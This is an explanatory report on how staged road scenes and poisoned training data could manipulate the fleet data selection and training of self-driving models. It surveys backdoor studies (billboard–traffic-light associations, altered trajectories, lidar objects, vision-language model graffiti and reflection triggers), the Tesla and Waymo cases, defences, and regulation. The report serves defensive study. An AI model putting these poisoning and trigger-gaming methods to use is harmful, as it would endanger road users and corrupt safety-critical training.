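Targeted selection improves driving models, so developers are unlikely to give it up just because someone might exploit it. In 2020, Haussmann and colleagues tested it on detecting people and bicycles at night, a known weakness. An active learning system chose 19,000 images from two million, and experts chose the same number by hand.

The active learner's images improved the detection score for bicycles by 5.9 per cent and for people by 3.3 per cent. The experts' images improved these scores by 1.4 and 0.7 per cent. (The paper's text gives 1.1 for the last figure, but its table gives 0.74.) The active learner had selected half of the test images, which probably favoured it. On test images that only the experts had chosen, the score for bicycles improved by 3.2 per cent with the active learner's images and 2.3 per cent with the experts', and the improvements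 for people were almost the same.

Haussmann and colleagues also noticed that choosing frames by score alone tends to pick consecutive, nearly identical ones. In a separate test, the best methods that also selected for variety reached about 71.3, compared with 70.4 for score alone and 69.7 for random choice.

Variety matters even more in newer work on complete driving models. Dimlioglu and colleagues started with 1,000 ten-second clips and added 4,000 from a pool of about 31,500. They scored the models on a combination of nine measures, such as avoiding collisions and staying in the lane.

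| How the 4,000 clips were chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No clips added | 72.0 |
| By uncertainty | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| For variety (Core-Set) | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC | 84.3 |

MOSAIC matched the result of random selection with 18 per cent as many clips. On a second dataset, which already concentrated on difficult situations, it used 2,400 clips to match the result of using all 4,141 available.

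The uncertainty rule did much worse than random choice, although uncertainty had helped Nvidia's object detector. Nvidia's study measured uncertainty about objects, while this one measured uncertainty about which path to drive. The result is mildly reassuring about staged scenes, because the laboratory attacks on active learning relied on uncertainty, and a developer who followed this study would instead choose clips for variety, which gives little weight to repeats.

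Developers can also use selection to shrink a large dataset without making rare scenes more common. In *Are All Data Necessary?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed up to 40 per cent of a driving dataset without reducing the model's performance in simulation. Their method is designed to keep the smaller dataset statistically close to the original, based on the paths that cars drove. A staged object that nobody reacted to would add nothing unusual to those paths, so the method would be no more likely to keep that clip than an ordinary one.

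### Correcting for the selection

Most of these methods deliberately make the training data unlike ordinary driving, which creates a distortion called selection bias. For example, suppose a model fails in 20 per cent of scenes with tyres and 1 per cent of all others. Tyres are so rare that its true failure rate is almost exactly 1 per cent. In a dataset where 5 per cent of scenes contain tyres, the rate would appear to be nearly 2 per cent.

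The standard correction is to weight each clip by the inverse of its selection rate. In the worked example, each tyre clip gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and each of the other clips gets a weight of 10,000. The 50 natural tyre clips then count as 100 moments and the other 10,000 clips count as 100 million, which restores the original proportions.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapt this idea to a system that picks examples one after another and never picks the same one twice. The m-th example gets the weight

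vₘ = 1 + ((N − M) / (N − m)) · (1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where N is the number of examples in the pool, M is the number the system will pick in total, and q is the probability with which it picked this one. If every remaining example was equally likely, the weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and 100 picks, a first example that was ten times as likely as average gets a weight of about 0.19, and one that was half as likely gets 1.9.

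The correction removes the bias completely only if every example had some chance of selection. Upload triggers with a fixed threshold don't meet this condition, because a scene that always scores below the threshold never reaches the developer. Weighting can't make up for missing clips, so the developer would also need some clips chosen at random.

Full correction would also defeat the purpose of collecting rare scenes. With the original proportions restored, natural tyres would account for one millionth of the training signal, and a model that failed on every one of them would look almost as good as a model that recognised them all. Developers give tyres more weight than their frequency justifies because mistakes with them might cause a crash.

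Correction doesn't always improve a model. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, but made small neural networks slightly worse in most tests. Their explanation is that neural networks tend to fit their training examples too closely, and that training on unusually hard examples partly counteracts this. They recommend the correction more strongly for measuring a finished model's performance, where leaving the selection uncorrected has no such benefit.

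Inverse weighting would not reduce the staged share of the tyre clips either. The developer can't tell staged clips from natural ones, so all 70 get the same weight of 2. The 20 staged clips count as 40 moments and the 50 natural ones as 100, so the staged share is still 29 per cent.

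## What retraining on staged scenes does to a driving model

A staged scene can make up a large share of a rare class without doing harm, because the effect depends on what the model learns from it. If the labels are correct, retraining may just make the model better at handling that scene. It may also change how the model drives elsewhere, such as by making it brake more readily. A false association is most useful to an attacker, because it makes the model respond to a harmless feature in places where that response is wrong.

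### Better handling and changed habits

Before trying to make a model worse, Patel and colleagues measured how much retraining on accurate local pictures could improve it. They trained a traffic-light classifier in one simulated town, where it was right 99.57 per cent of the time, but in a second town it was right only 65.51 per cent of the time. Retraining on pictures from the second town raised that to 98.25 per cent.

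Correctly labelled clips of staged tyres could help a developer in the same way, and some outsiders might want to help. People who live near an awkward junction, for instance, have good reason to want cars to handle it better. But one staged tyre would add little, because 20 clips of it would all show the same tyre.

The model's driving can change more generally if it can't tell the staged scene from ordinary ones. Suppose that a model learns to copy drivers, and that training minimises the squared difference between its braking and theirs. If two kinds of scene look the same to the model, the best it can do is brake by the average amount:

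b = (n₁b₁ + n₂b₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clips of each kind, and b₁ and b₂ are how hard the drivers braked. In an invented example, 1,000 clips show shadows that drivers ignored, and 50 show a dark staged object that drivers braked for at 4 metres per second squared. The model would brake at about 0.19 for both, which a passenger would hardly feel. If the developer trained on the staged clips ten times as often, the model would brake at 1.33, and the car would slow noticeably for every shadow.

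Staged scenes could also make a model less cautious. If drivers pass a staged object without reacting, the model learns from the clips to ignore similar objects. In both cases the change disappears if the model learns to tell staged scenes from real ones.

An outsider would probably find it easier to teach a model one false association than to change how it drives in general. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, attacks that degrade a whole system typically require broader access to the data than targeted attacks, which can succeed with a few well-chosen samples.

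### Billboards that matched the traffic lights

Patel and colleagues used billboards to create a false association. Their simulated car drove around the second town, which had 37 traffic lights, and saved camera pictures whenever it was within 35 metres of a light. Some of the lights had an electronic billboard beside them that showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. The labels always gave the light's true colour.

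After retraining the classifier on these pictures, Patel and colleagues swapped the billboards, so that green came with the cat, red with the fish and yellow with the dog. A classifier that had not been trained on the matching billboards correctly classified 98.25 per cent of pictures with billboards, so the billboards alone did not cause many errors. The classifiers that had been trained on the matching billboards did much worse.

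| Lights with matching billboards in training | Share of the town's lights | Accuracy at the same lights after the swap | Accuracy at all lights | Accuracy at all lights, billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | – | 35% |

Billboards at the first three lights lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, while going from 9 lights to 18 lowered it by only another 2. With billboards at every light, the classifier was about as accurate as guessing among three equally common colours. It would have been wrong every time if it had relied only on the billboards, so it must still have relied partly on the lights.

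The association also spread to lights that had no billboard during training. The paper's text presents the 85 per cent figure as a result for new locations, but its graph labels it as covering all locations. The discrepancy hardly matters for the case with three lights, because if every light supplied the same number of pictures and those three averaged 77 per cent, the other 34 must have averaged about 86 per cent.

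The choice of picture made little difference. With other pictures on 18 billboards, accuracy still fell from 99.28 to 64 per cent. Retraining only the last layers, about a fifth of the network's parameters, helped somewhat. Patel and colleagues found that accuracy at the 18 altered lights was then 73.7 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent when they retrained the whole network.

A much simpler classifier helps explain why so few lights had such a large effect. Suppose it only has to tell red from green, and adds up the evidence from the light and the billboard:

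s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A positive score means red. The light's input, x₁, is 1 for red and −1 for green. The billboard's input, x₂, is a or −a in the same way, or 0 if there is no billboard, and a is how much more the billboard stands out than the light. Both weights start at zero, and a fraction f of the lights have billboards. The first step of training sets w₁ to some number c and w₂ to c·f·a. After the swap, the light pushes the score the right way by c, while the billboard pushes it the wrong way by c·f·a². The classifier gets the colour wrong if

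f·a² > 1

With billboards at three of 37 lights, this happens when a is more than about 3.5. A billboard takes up far more of the picture than a traffic light, so a difference of that size is plausible. If only one light in a thousand had a billboard, a would have to exceed about 32. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the real classifier had many more inputs and had already learned about lights in the first town.

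The experiment had no upload trigger, so nothing favoured the lights with billboards. In a large fleet, those lights would make up a far smaller share of the data. If they were one light in 10,000, they would have to be selected at nearly 900 times the rate of other lights to make up 8 per cent of the training pictures, as in the case with three lights. A trigger is unlikely to favour a working traffic light beside a picture of a dog that strongly. The experiment more closely resembles a company retraining its model for one new city.

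Patel and colleagues also don't report how accurate the retrained classifiers were at lights with no billboard nearby, so it is unclear whether ordinary testing would have revealed the problem.

### Patterns made of traffic

In other experiments the backdoor pattern is the way nearby vehicles move. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, attacked models that predict where other road users will go. They used two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse. With Argoverse, the models take two seconds of movement as input and predict the next three.

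The attack poisoned 5 per cent of the training data, which for Argoverse is about 10,000 of 206,000 recordings. In each poisoned recording, it slightly altered the path of the vehicle nearest to the self-driving car and gave that vehicle a false future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. It then bent the road in the recording's map so that the false path looked like a normal turn.

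Before the attack, the prediction model HiVT had an average error of 0.66 metres. Afterwards, its average error was 0.75 metres on normal data and 3.67 metres when a vehicle followed the altered path, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The attack made the prediction at least a metre worse in 91 per cent of cases. Altering four vehicles instead of one raised this to 98 per cent, but the share of ordinary predictions that stayed accurate fell from 95 to 71 per cent, so the developer would have been more likely to notice the attack.

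The poisoning worked even though the attacker had prepared it on a different model from the target. It was less reliable in that the average error of a model called TNT on ordinary data rose from 0.95 metres to between 1.14 and 2.09 metres, depending on which model the attacker had used. The pictures that Zhi and colleagues tuned to look uncertain did not transfer between models, but a false association can, because it only has to be something that many models would learn from the same data.

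The attack's success also depended on which recordings the attacker altered. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues chose those with the largest effect on training. When they chose at random, the success rate fell from 91 to 86 per cent for HiVT and from 89 to 71 per cent for another model, LaneGCN. A developer who favours informative clips might therefore make some poisoned clips more effective. However, nobody could have produced these recordings just by driving, because a driver can't bend the road on the map.

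*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* describes an attack on complete driving models in a simulator. One pattern was two cars passing the self-driving car at the same moment, after which it suddenly turned left. The attacker was a dishonest annotator who changed the recorded driving actions and the rewards used to score the driving. The model received a summary of its surroundings rather than camera images.

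The attack was much weaker in one test of a model that learned by imitating recorded driving. On the hardest roads, this model failed to reach its destination on 31 per cent of trips with the pattern and 35 per cent without it. This doesn't show that imitation protects a model, because the model drove poorly to begin with, and on the easiest roads the attack made it fail on 90 per cent of trips.

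After training on two cars passing together, the best-performing model at first also swerved when only one car passed, and it failed on every such trip. The researchers then added recordings of similar traffic in which the car drove correctly. Failures with one passing car fell to between 0 and 11 per cent, while the attack with two cars still worked. Ordinary clips of one car passing could have the same effect in a fleet, making the false association narrower but harder for the developer to find.

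### Objects, riders and graffiti

The attack on a lidar object detector in *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) is closer to a staged scene, because the attacker changes only the scene and leaves all labels correct. A few cars in the training data carry an unusual object, so the model learns to treat the object as a feature of cars. When the object later appears with a pedestrian or cyclist, the model detects a car instead.

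The attack used 16 altered recordings out of 3,260. A specially shaped object made the model mistake pedestrians and cyclists for cars 73 per cent of the time, but a random shape also did so 42 per cent of the time, so an attacker may not need to know much about the model. With a second lidar model, the special shape did worse than the random one at the default setting, even though Parsons and Li had altered 10 per cent of the recordings.

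These results call for caution. The main comparison is between two poisoned models, so some of the failures may have come from the extra lidar points around the person rather than from anything the model had learned. The first model's detection score on normal data also fell by 6.1 points, which a developer could notice. Parsons and Li added the object to existing recordings digitally and leave open whether the attack would work with a real object.

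In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a world model, which predicts the next frames of video from recent camera footage. They edited clips so that an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet was visible in the first four frames and missing from the next four. After training on these clips, the world model predicted an empty road whenever such a rider appeared. A separate planning model, trained only on correct driving, relied on this prediction and planned to continue straight ahead.

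Here too the effect spread to similar scenes. The failure occurred with 24.6 per cent of riders in blue and 31.4 per cent of yellow bicycles, compared with 86.2 per cent of the intended riders. Shuai and colleagues checked the planned paths but did not let the model drive. In their clips, a rider on an open road also vanishes between frames, which can't be staged.

Other researchers have attacked vision-language models, which take in camera images and answer questions about driving in words. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a two-part pattern, graffiti on a wall and a question in a different language. An outsider could paint the wall but could not control the questions the model receives from the car's software or the answers it trains on. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*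 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added faint reflections to images and put long, irrelevant text before the correct answers to delay the car's decisions, since longer answers take longer to produce.

| Study | Share poisoned | Result with the pattern | What the attacker edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | 5% | Average error of 3.67 m, against 0.75 m without it (HiVT) | Paths and road layouts |
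| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks* | 10% | 56–100% of trips failed, against 0–34% without it (best-performing model) | Recorded actions and rewards |
| Parsons and Li | 0.5% | 73% of people and cyclists reported as cars | Lidar points only |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% | 86.2% unsafe plans, against 12.5% for a clean model | Video frames |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5–10% | 87–90% success on average | Images, questions and answers |
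| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 10% | 0–46% long answers | Images and answers |

Most of these attackers could edit the recordings, which someone at the roadside can't do. Their poisoned data also usually made up several per cent of the training set, while the staged tyre clips in the earlier worked example made up at most 1.4 per cent.

A few recordings may be enough if they show the behaviour the attacker wants. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in a robot model that required replacing only five of 500 demonstrations, or 1 per cent. Each replacement was a complete simulator recording of a robot successfully doing what the attacker wanted. With cars, this would be more like an owner driving a certain manoeuvre than someone leaving an object by the road.

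### When developers choose whose data comes first

Developers themselves sometimes direct data collection towards particular people or places. In July 2024, Business Insider reported that Tesla had prioritized data from its chief executive, Elon Musk, and from well-known drivers who post videos of its driving software. According to Electrek (2024), the report drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one anonymous. The employees said that Musk's clips received meticulous scrutiny and that the other drivers' data got "VIP" treatment.

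Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Prioritizing FSD Development for Elon Musk and Influencers* adds that Tesla told its data annotators to prioritize these clips. Employees said the software had become better suited to the routes these people drove, and one said Tesla seemed to be "purposely making his car better".

If this is true, a few drivers had an unusual influence on the model, but the evidence is employees' accounts, not measurements of how the cars drove on those routes. Any improvement could have other causes. Electrek's writer had already suspected that Tesla trained mainly on roads on the American west coast, which would have improved the software there for everyone. Engineers who saw a mistake in one of Musk's clips could also have collected similar scenes from other cars. The priority applied to clips Tesla already had, so it isn't evidence about upload triggers.

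Peterson reported in The Information that Tesla had also worked to perfect its driving in particular areas, such as San Francisco's Sunset District, where a former employee said the Autopilot team had noticed problems. An outsider could probably draw similar attention to a place only by making it look difficult for the software.

### Recording school buses in Austin

Waymo's work with the school district in Austin, Texas, is an example of staging scenes for the developer's benefit. Its driverless taxis had been illegally passing school buses stopped to pick up or drop off children. By late November 2025 the district had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, according to a letter in an investigation file of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had updated the software.

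The Washington Times (2025) reports that Waymo installed new software on the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and was collecting data on school buses with the district. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, quotes the company as saying that the data collection covered "various light patterns". A photograph in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) shows Waymo testing its software on the district's buses that December.

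The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24. The rate was lower than in the autumn, but the numbers are small and the period included the Christmas holidays.

One of the January cases shows why it is hard to judge the recordings by this count. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the taxi stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Better training data might have made the question unnecessary, but the remote worker made the immediate mistake.

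In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

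The recordings could explain the lack of citations since March, but so could later software updates or better answers from remote workers, and schools were closed for part of that time. These accounts don't show whether Waymo trained on the recordings or, if it did, when the resulting model reached the cars. To measure the effect of the recordings, Waymo would have to train the same model with and without them and test both versions on the same school buses.

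### What happens in later rounds

Even if staged clips change a model once, the developer will retrain it many times. A later round usually adds new clips, which dilute the old ones. Suppose that the 20 staged tyre clips stay in the training set and the fleet sends 50 natural ones before each round. After r rounds, the staged share of the tyre clips is

20 / (50r + 20)

The figure is 29 per cent after the first round, 7 per cent after the fifth and 4 per cent after the tenth. An outsider who keeps a scene in place can slow the decline, but each round gives the developer another chance to notice the repetition.

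Retraining can also make a staged scene less likely to be selected again. If a model's confidence that an object is a tyre rather than a shadow rises from 60 to 98 per cent, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.10, and an uncertainty trigger that marked the scene before will probably no longer do so. A trigger that detects only tyres will keep marking the scene until engineers switch it off. Under the US version of Tesla's patent, however, that trigger would stop once the driving network could recognise the tyre by itself.

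A false association may last longer than the staged clips' share of the training data suggests. In the simplified traffic-light classifier, a picture with no billboard has x₂ = 0, so training on it leaves the billboard's weight unchanged. If the developer continues training the existing model, the association could remain however many ordinary traffic lights are added. If the developer trains a new model from scratch on all the data, more ordinary lights help because they make f smaller. With ten times as many lights and still only three billboards, a would have to be more than about 11 for the billboard to win.

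Training on pictures in which the billboard and the light disagree weakens the false association, because the billboard then predicts the wrong colour. An attacker who swaps the billboards creates such pictures. Some cars will stop at green or start to move at red, and their drivers will brake or take over, which can trigger an upload. If labellers then mark the true colour of the light, the next round of training will weaken the association, but some cars will already have misread the lights.

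## How upload and selection rules can be made harder to game

Good rules for choosing clips could limit one staged scene's influence on the model. A developer can limit how many clips it takes from one source, collect some clips at random, make its rules harder to predict, or wait for more evidence before giving a scene extra weight. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of any of these measures against staged road scenes, and the closest experiments used small images.

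### Limits on each car and place

The 30-minute limit in Tesla's patent restrains a single car but does little about a fixed scene that many cars pass. A limit on each place works better there. Suppose the developer keeps at most c clips from any one place in a given period, and an outsider stages scenes in k places. The number of staged clips S then can't exceed

S ≤ c · k

no matter how many cars drive past. With a limit of three, the staged tyre in the earlier worked example contributes three clips instead of 20. To get 20 clips into the dataset, the outsider would have to stage the scene in seven places.

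If the 50 natural tyre clips in that example all came from different places, the staged share of the class would fall from 29 to 6 per cent. But several cars may also film the same natural tyre. If the natural clips come from m places and every place reaches the limit, the staged share is

c·k / (c·k + c·m) = k / (k + m)

Making the limit on clips per place stricter doesn't help, because it reduces staged and natural clips in the same proportion. One staged tyre among ten natural ones makes up 9 per cent of the class whether the limit is one clip or three. The share depends on the number of places, so a busy road no longer gives the outsider an advantage.

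The limit of three clips applies to one period, so if it resets every day and the scene stays up for a month, the developer can end up with 90 clips of it. The number of clips also depends on how the developer defines a place. If the developer divides the map into 100-metre squares and counts clips by the car's position, a large object visible from 250 metres away could appear in clips from at least three squares. Counting by the object's estimated position avoids this, but a scene that moves would still get a new allowance at each place.

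The main drawback of the limit is that it also excludes useful views of real hazards. Suppose a fallen tree could appear in eight equally likely kinds of view, differing in lane, light and weather. Three random clips would cover 2.6 of them on average, and 20 would cover 7.4. The first three clips to arrive might cover fewer than three random ones, because cars that pass within a few minutes of one another record the tree in the same light. The developer could instead upload more clips and keep the three that differ most, but it would pay to transmit the clips it discarded.

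### Checking before collecting more

A limit for each place conflicts with the location rule in Karpathy's patent. In the earlier example, that rule raised the number of uploads from about 200 to 960.

A check after the first ten uploads would prevent most of that growth. A reviewer could look at the clips and decide how many more the developer needs. If the reviewer allowed 40 more, the total would be 50. The reviewer has to judge whether more clips of this particular tyre would teach the model anything, which doesn't depend on whether someone staged it. Checking only that the tyre is really there would not help, because a staged tyre would pass.

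A road crew may clear a real obstruction before anyone has checked the clips, so the server could automatically accept a small number of extra uploads and hold back the rest until the review.

### Random uploads for comparison

Triggered uploads don't show how common a scene is on the road, because the trigger has already changed the proportions. To find out, the developer can have cars send some moments chosen at random. If x of n random clips show the scene, the estimated frequency is x/n, with a typical error of

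√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true frequency. For something that appears in one moment in a hundred, 100,000 random clips would contain about 1,000 examples, and the typical error would be about 3 per cent of the estimate.

A developer with a good estimate of the frequency and the selection rate can calculate how many triggered clips to expect. In the tyre example, it would expect 50 and receive 70. A count of 50 would typically vary by about seven in either direction by chance, so 20 extra clips would be worth investigating.

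Random uploads can't audit the rarest classes, such as tyres, where a few staged clips make the most difference. At a rate of one clip in a million, 100,000 random clips contain 0.1 examples on average, and about nine such samples in ten contain none. Finding none would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that tyres appear in fewer than about one clip in 33,000. To expect 100 examples, the developer would need 100 million random clips, which at ten seconds each would take people about 280,000 hours to watch. Software could screen the clips first, but if it raised one false alarm per million clips, it would report as many false tyres as real ones.

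Random clips are more useful against false associations that involve something common. If a tenth of the random clips show a traffic light, the developer has 10,000 lights to study. Suppose that only ten of these (0.1 per cent) have a picture of a dog nearby, compared with 8 per cent of the lights in the training set. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, but to find it, a person or program would first have to identify dog pictures as something to count.

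An outsider can do little to influence a random sample. If the fleet uploads one moment in a thousand at random, 40 cars that each pass a staged tyre once will add 0.04 random clips on average. Random sampling uses bandwidth on clips that nearly all show ordinary driving, but it also gives the developer the random clips required for inverse weighting.

### Changing and hiding the triggers

Swapping classifiers often, as Tesla's patent allows, would make an outsider's knowledge less useful. For example, someone who needed two weeks to work out a rule and stage a scene for it would miss a campaign that lasted one week.

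Changing triggers is less effective against someone who guesses that developers want clips of tyres and leaves a staged scene in place. If each car runs the tyre classifier half the time, the developer gets 10 staged clips instead of 20 and 25 natural ones instead of 50. The developer loses half its tyre clips, and the staged share is still 29 per cent.

Random thresholds have a similar weakness. If each car picks its threshold at random between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of using 0.5, a scene that scores 0.51 sets off the trigger 55 per cent of the time, but one that scores 0.9 still sets it off every time. An ordinary tyre in plain view would probably score well above that range. The Double-Cross pictures all had margins below 0.3, so they would have passed any limit picked at random between 0.3 and 0.7.

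Secrecy protects some rules much better than others. When Zhi and colleagues tried their tuned pictures on a different model, selection fell to the level of random choice, so a developer has good reason to keep its models' parameters secret. Hiding that it collects clips of tyres or tunnel exits helps much less, because people can guess that.

The case against secrecy is that outsiders can't find weaknesses in a rule they can't see. NIST explains that researchers study attacks by people who know everything about a system mainly to learn how it holds up in the worst case and to evaluate defences. It cites work in which researchers tailored attacks to 13 existing defences against evasion and got past all of them. A selection rule that has only faced attackers who didn't understand it may be just as fragile. Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to learn whether a company favours certain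 drivers or neighbourhoods, as Tesla employees said their company did.

A developer could give independent testers the current triggers and models in confidence, and publish old triggers once they no longer run in any car. A tester could still leak the rules, and the old triggers would give outsiders a good idea of what the new ones look like.

### Combining acquisition functions

Zhi and colleagues suggest that developers choose randomly among several acquisition functions or combine them, so that an attacker can't tune pictures for one fixed rule. They didn't test this, but their results show how often other rules picked pictures tuned for entropy. The table gives the share of altered pictures that each rule picked in the first round, when altered pictures made up 0.5 per cent of the pool. The least confidence rule picks the pictures whose most likely answer has the lowest probability.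 The rows for clothing and house numbers use the second, less effective backdoor pattern.

| Pictures | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped pattern | 89.4% | 95.8% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10, second pattern | 80.8% | 88.6% | 25.6% |
| Clothing, second pattern | 60.6% | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| House numbers, second pattern | 100% | 99.8% | 25.4% |

Combining entropy with least confidence would achieve almost nothing, because the two rules rank the same pictures highly. The margin rule differs enough from entropy to help, at least against an attacker who doesn't expect it. If a picture had to be a first-round choice under both the entropy and margin rules, at most 16 of the 50 striped CIFAR-10 pictures could be selected, compared with about 45 under entropy alone.

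How the developer combines the rules matters as much as which ones it picks. If entropy filled half the places in each batch and margin the other half, the tuned pictures could still take most of the places that entropy filled. Choosing one of the two rules at random would let through an average of 61 per cent of the striped pictures in the first round. Later rounds might not add many more. Zhi and colleagues found that most altered pictures left over from the first round were not selected later, perhaps because retraining had moved the decision boundary away from them.

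An attacker who knows that a developer combines entropy and margin rules can try to satisfy both with a picture for which the model gives every answer the same probability, since such a picture has the highest possible entropy and a margin of zero. A rule that favours variety would complement entropy better than the margin rule does, because it penalises repeated scenes however uncertain the model is about them. With any combination, the developer may miss some clips that its best single rule would have chosen.

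### Independent sightings and a record of each choice

Staged clips gain much of their influence when the developer trains on a rare class more often. The developer could wait to do this until the fleet has seen that kind of scene in several unconnected places, on different days. If twenty cars film the same tyre, their clips confirm that it was there but should count as one sighting, because one person could have put it there.

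If a new kind of scene needed five sightings before it gained any extra weight, an outsider would have to stage it five times. This requirement gives less protection for a class like tyres, which already has enough natural examples to qualify. For such a class, the developer would also have to base the weight on sightings instead of clips, so that 20 clips of one tyre count once.

Waiting for sightings in five places delays the response to real hazards. If the fleet comes across a new kind of obstacle in two places a month, reaching five takes two and a half months on average. An awkward junction that exists in only one town would never qualify, even if cars regularly made dangerous mistakes there. Engineers would need a way to make exceptions, and a convincing staged scene might then qualify for one.

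To count sightings, the developer has to know where each clip came from and why it was chosen. In Karpathy's patent, cars already send much of this information with each clip. A fuller record would add the trigger version, the threshold, whether the location rule had overridden the score, and which acquisition function later picked the clip for labelling. If engineers found that the model reacted strangely to billboards, they could look up the clips that caused it, remove them and retrain.

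NIST's list of protections against data poisoning includes records of where data came from and proof that nobody has altered it. These guard against tampering with stored files, but a clip of a staged scene would pass both checks because it comes from a real car and nobody has changed it. Records of origin help against staged scenes only if someone searches them for patterns, such as many clips of a rare object from one street.

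Detailed records also make it easier to follow people's movements. Each car can count its own uploads, so the server can limit uploads per car without identifying which car sent a clip. Limiting uploads from each place requires a location, although a rough one may be enough.

### Unusual clips are useful and suspicious

Another possible defence is to discard suspicious-looking clips. Zhi and colleagues suggest using software to detect anomalies among the selected examples. The earlier Double-Cross paper objects that this conflicts with the purpose of active learning, because unusual examples are the ones the developer wants.

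In the tyre example, the developer received 10,070 clips, of which 70 showed tyres. A filter that removed the most unusual 1 per cent, or about 100 clips, could remove all 70 tyre clips, both the 20 staged ones and the 50 natural ones that the campaign was meant to find.

NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and notes that methods for cleaning training data rely on poisoned examples being different from normal ones. One such method compares the model's accuracy when trained with and without each example, and drops the examples that make it worse. An accurate picture of a staged tyre would probably make the model slightly better, so the method would keep it. It might also keep clips of a billboard that always matches the traffic light, unless the test included lights that the billboard didn't match. In its simplest form, the method also takes a lot of computation,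 because it requires retraining the model for every example.

Double-Cross also tested a defence that leaves the selection unchanged and makes the model less sensitive to the pattern. The defence, adversarial training, teaches a model to give the right answer even when a picture contains small amounts of carefully chosen noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 15.5 per cent of the time with a fainter pattern and 23.2 per cent with a stronger one, compared with more than 60 per cent against ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowered the model's accuracy on normal pictures from 95 to 90 per cent. It would probably help even less against a billboard or a tyre, because these are large, visible objects rather than faint noise.

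Repeated odd clips are a better warning sign of gaming than a single odd clip, which can do little harm. Many similar odd clips from one place in a short time could come from a staged scene, but they could also come from a lorry that has lost its load. Having a person review such groups takes some labour but avoids automatically discarding footage of a real hazard.

### What standards and regulations require

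UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on vehicle cyber security, is the rule that comes closest to covering manipulated selection. UNECE is the United Nations body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules. Authorities that apply the regulation may approve a new vehicle type only if the manufacturer has carried out an "exhaustive risk assessment" and protected the vehicle against the risks it identified.

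An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, but it doesn't mention training data or staged scenes. The nearest entries include false messages from a sender that imitates many vehicles, and physical interference with a sensor, for example with a magnet. A staged scene differs from both because many genuine cars accurately report the same arrangement and their sensors work properly. For some kinds of data manipulation, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources. Comparing camera and radar data wouldn't expose a staged tyre, but comparing data from different places might.

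Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and the assessment has to cover the vehicle's interactions with external systems, which could include a server that collects clips. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that a tyre on the road isn't a cyber threat. The annex's list of threats doesn't settle the matter. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records that a workshop of countries involved in the UN vehicle agreements concluded that the annex should not become a checklist.

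The regulation offers a model for outside scrutiny of secret rules. Manufacturers must give the authorities enough information to carry out their checks, even when it contains trade secrets, and the authorities must keep it confidential. Manufacturers must also monitor for attacks continually and report the results at least once a year. An authority could use these requirements to ask about upload triggers if it considered them relevant to the vehicle's security.

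ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a specification for the safety of AI in cars. It covers the same steps as the fleet learning loop, with sections on analysing the safety of datasets, collecting data from cars in use and retraining models. But its introduction and section headings mention only faults and shortcomings of the AI system, not deliberate manipulation of data. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The specification instead sets out principles that help a manufacturer argue that its own system is safe. NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and possible defences but doesn't require carmakers to adopt any of the defences.

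Newer UN rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), also leave much of the method to the manufacturer. UN News (2026) reported in June 2026 that they require audited safety management systems and continuous monitoring of how automated vehicles perform on the road. According to a March 2026 report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft rules relied more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

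Monitoring might reveal that cars had started braking for shadows after an update. But tracing the fault to a staged scene would require the manufacturer's records of which clips it had chosen for training and why.
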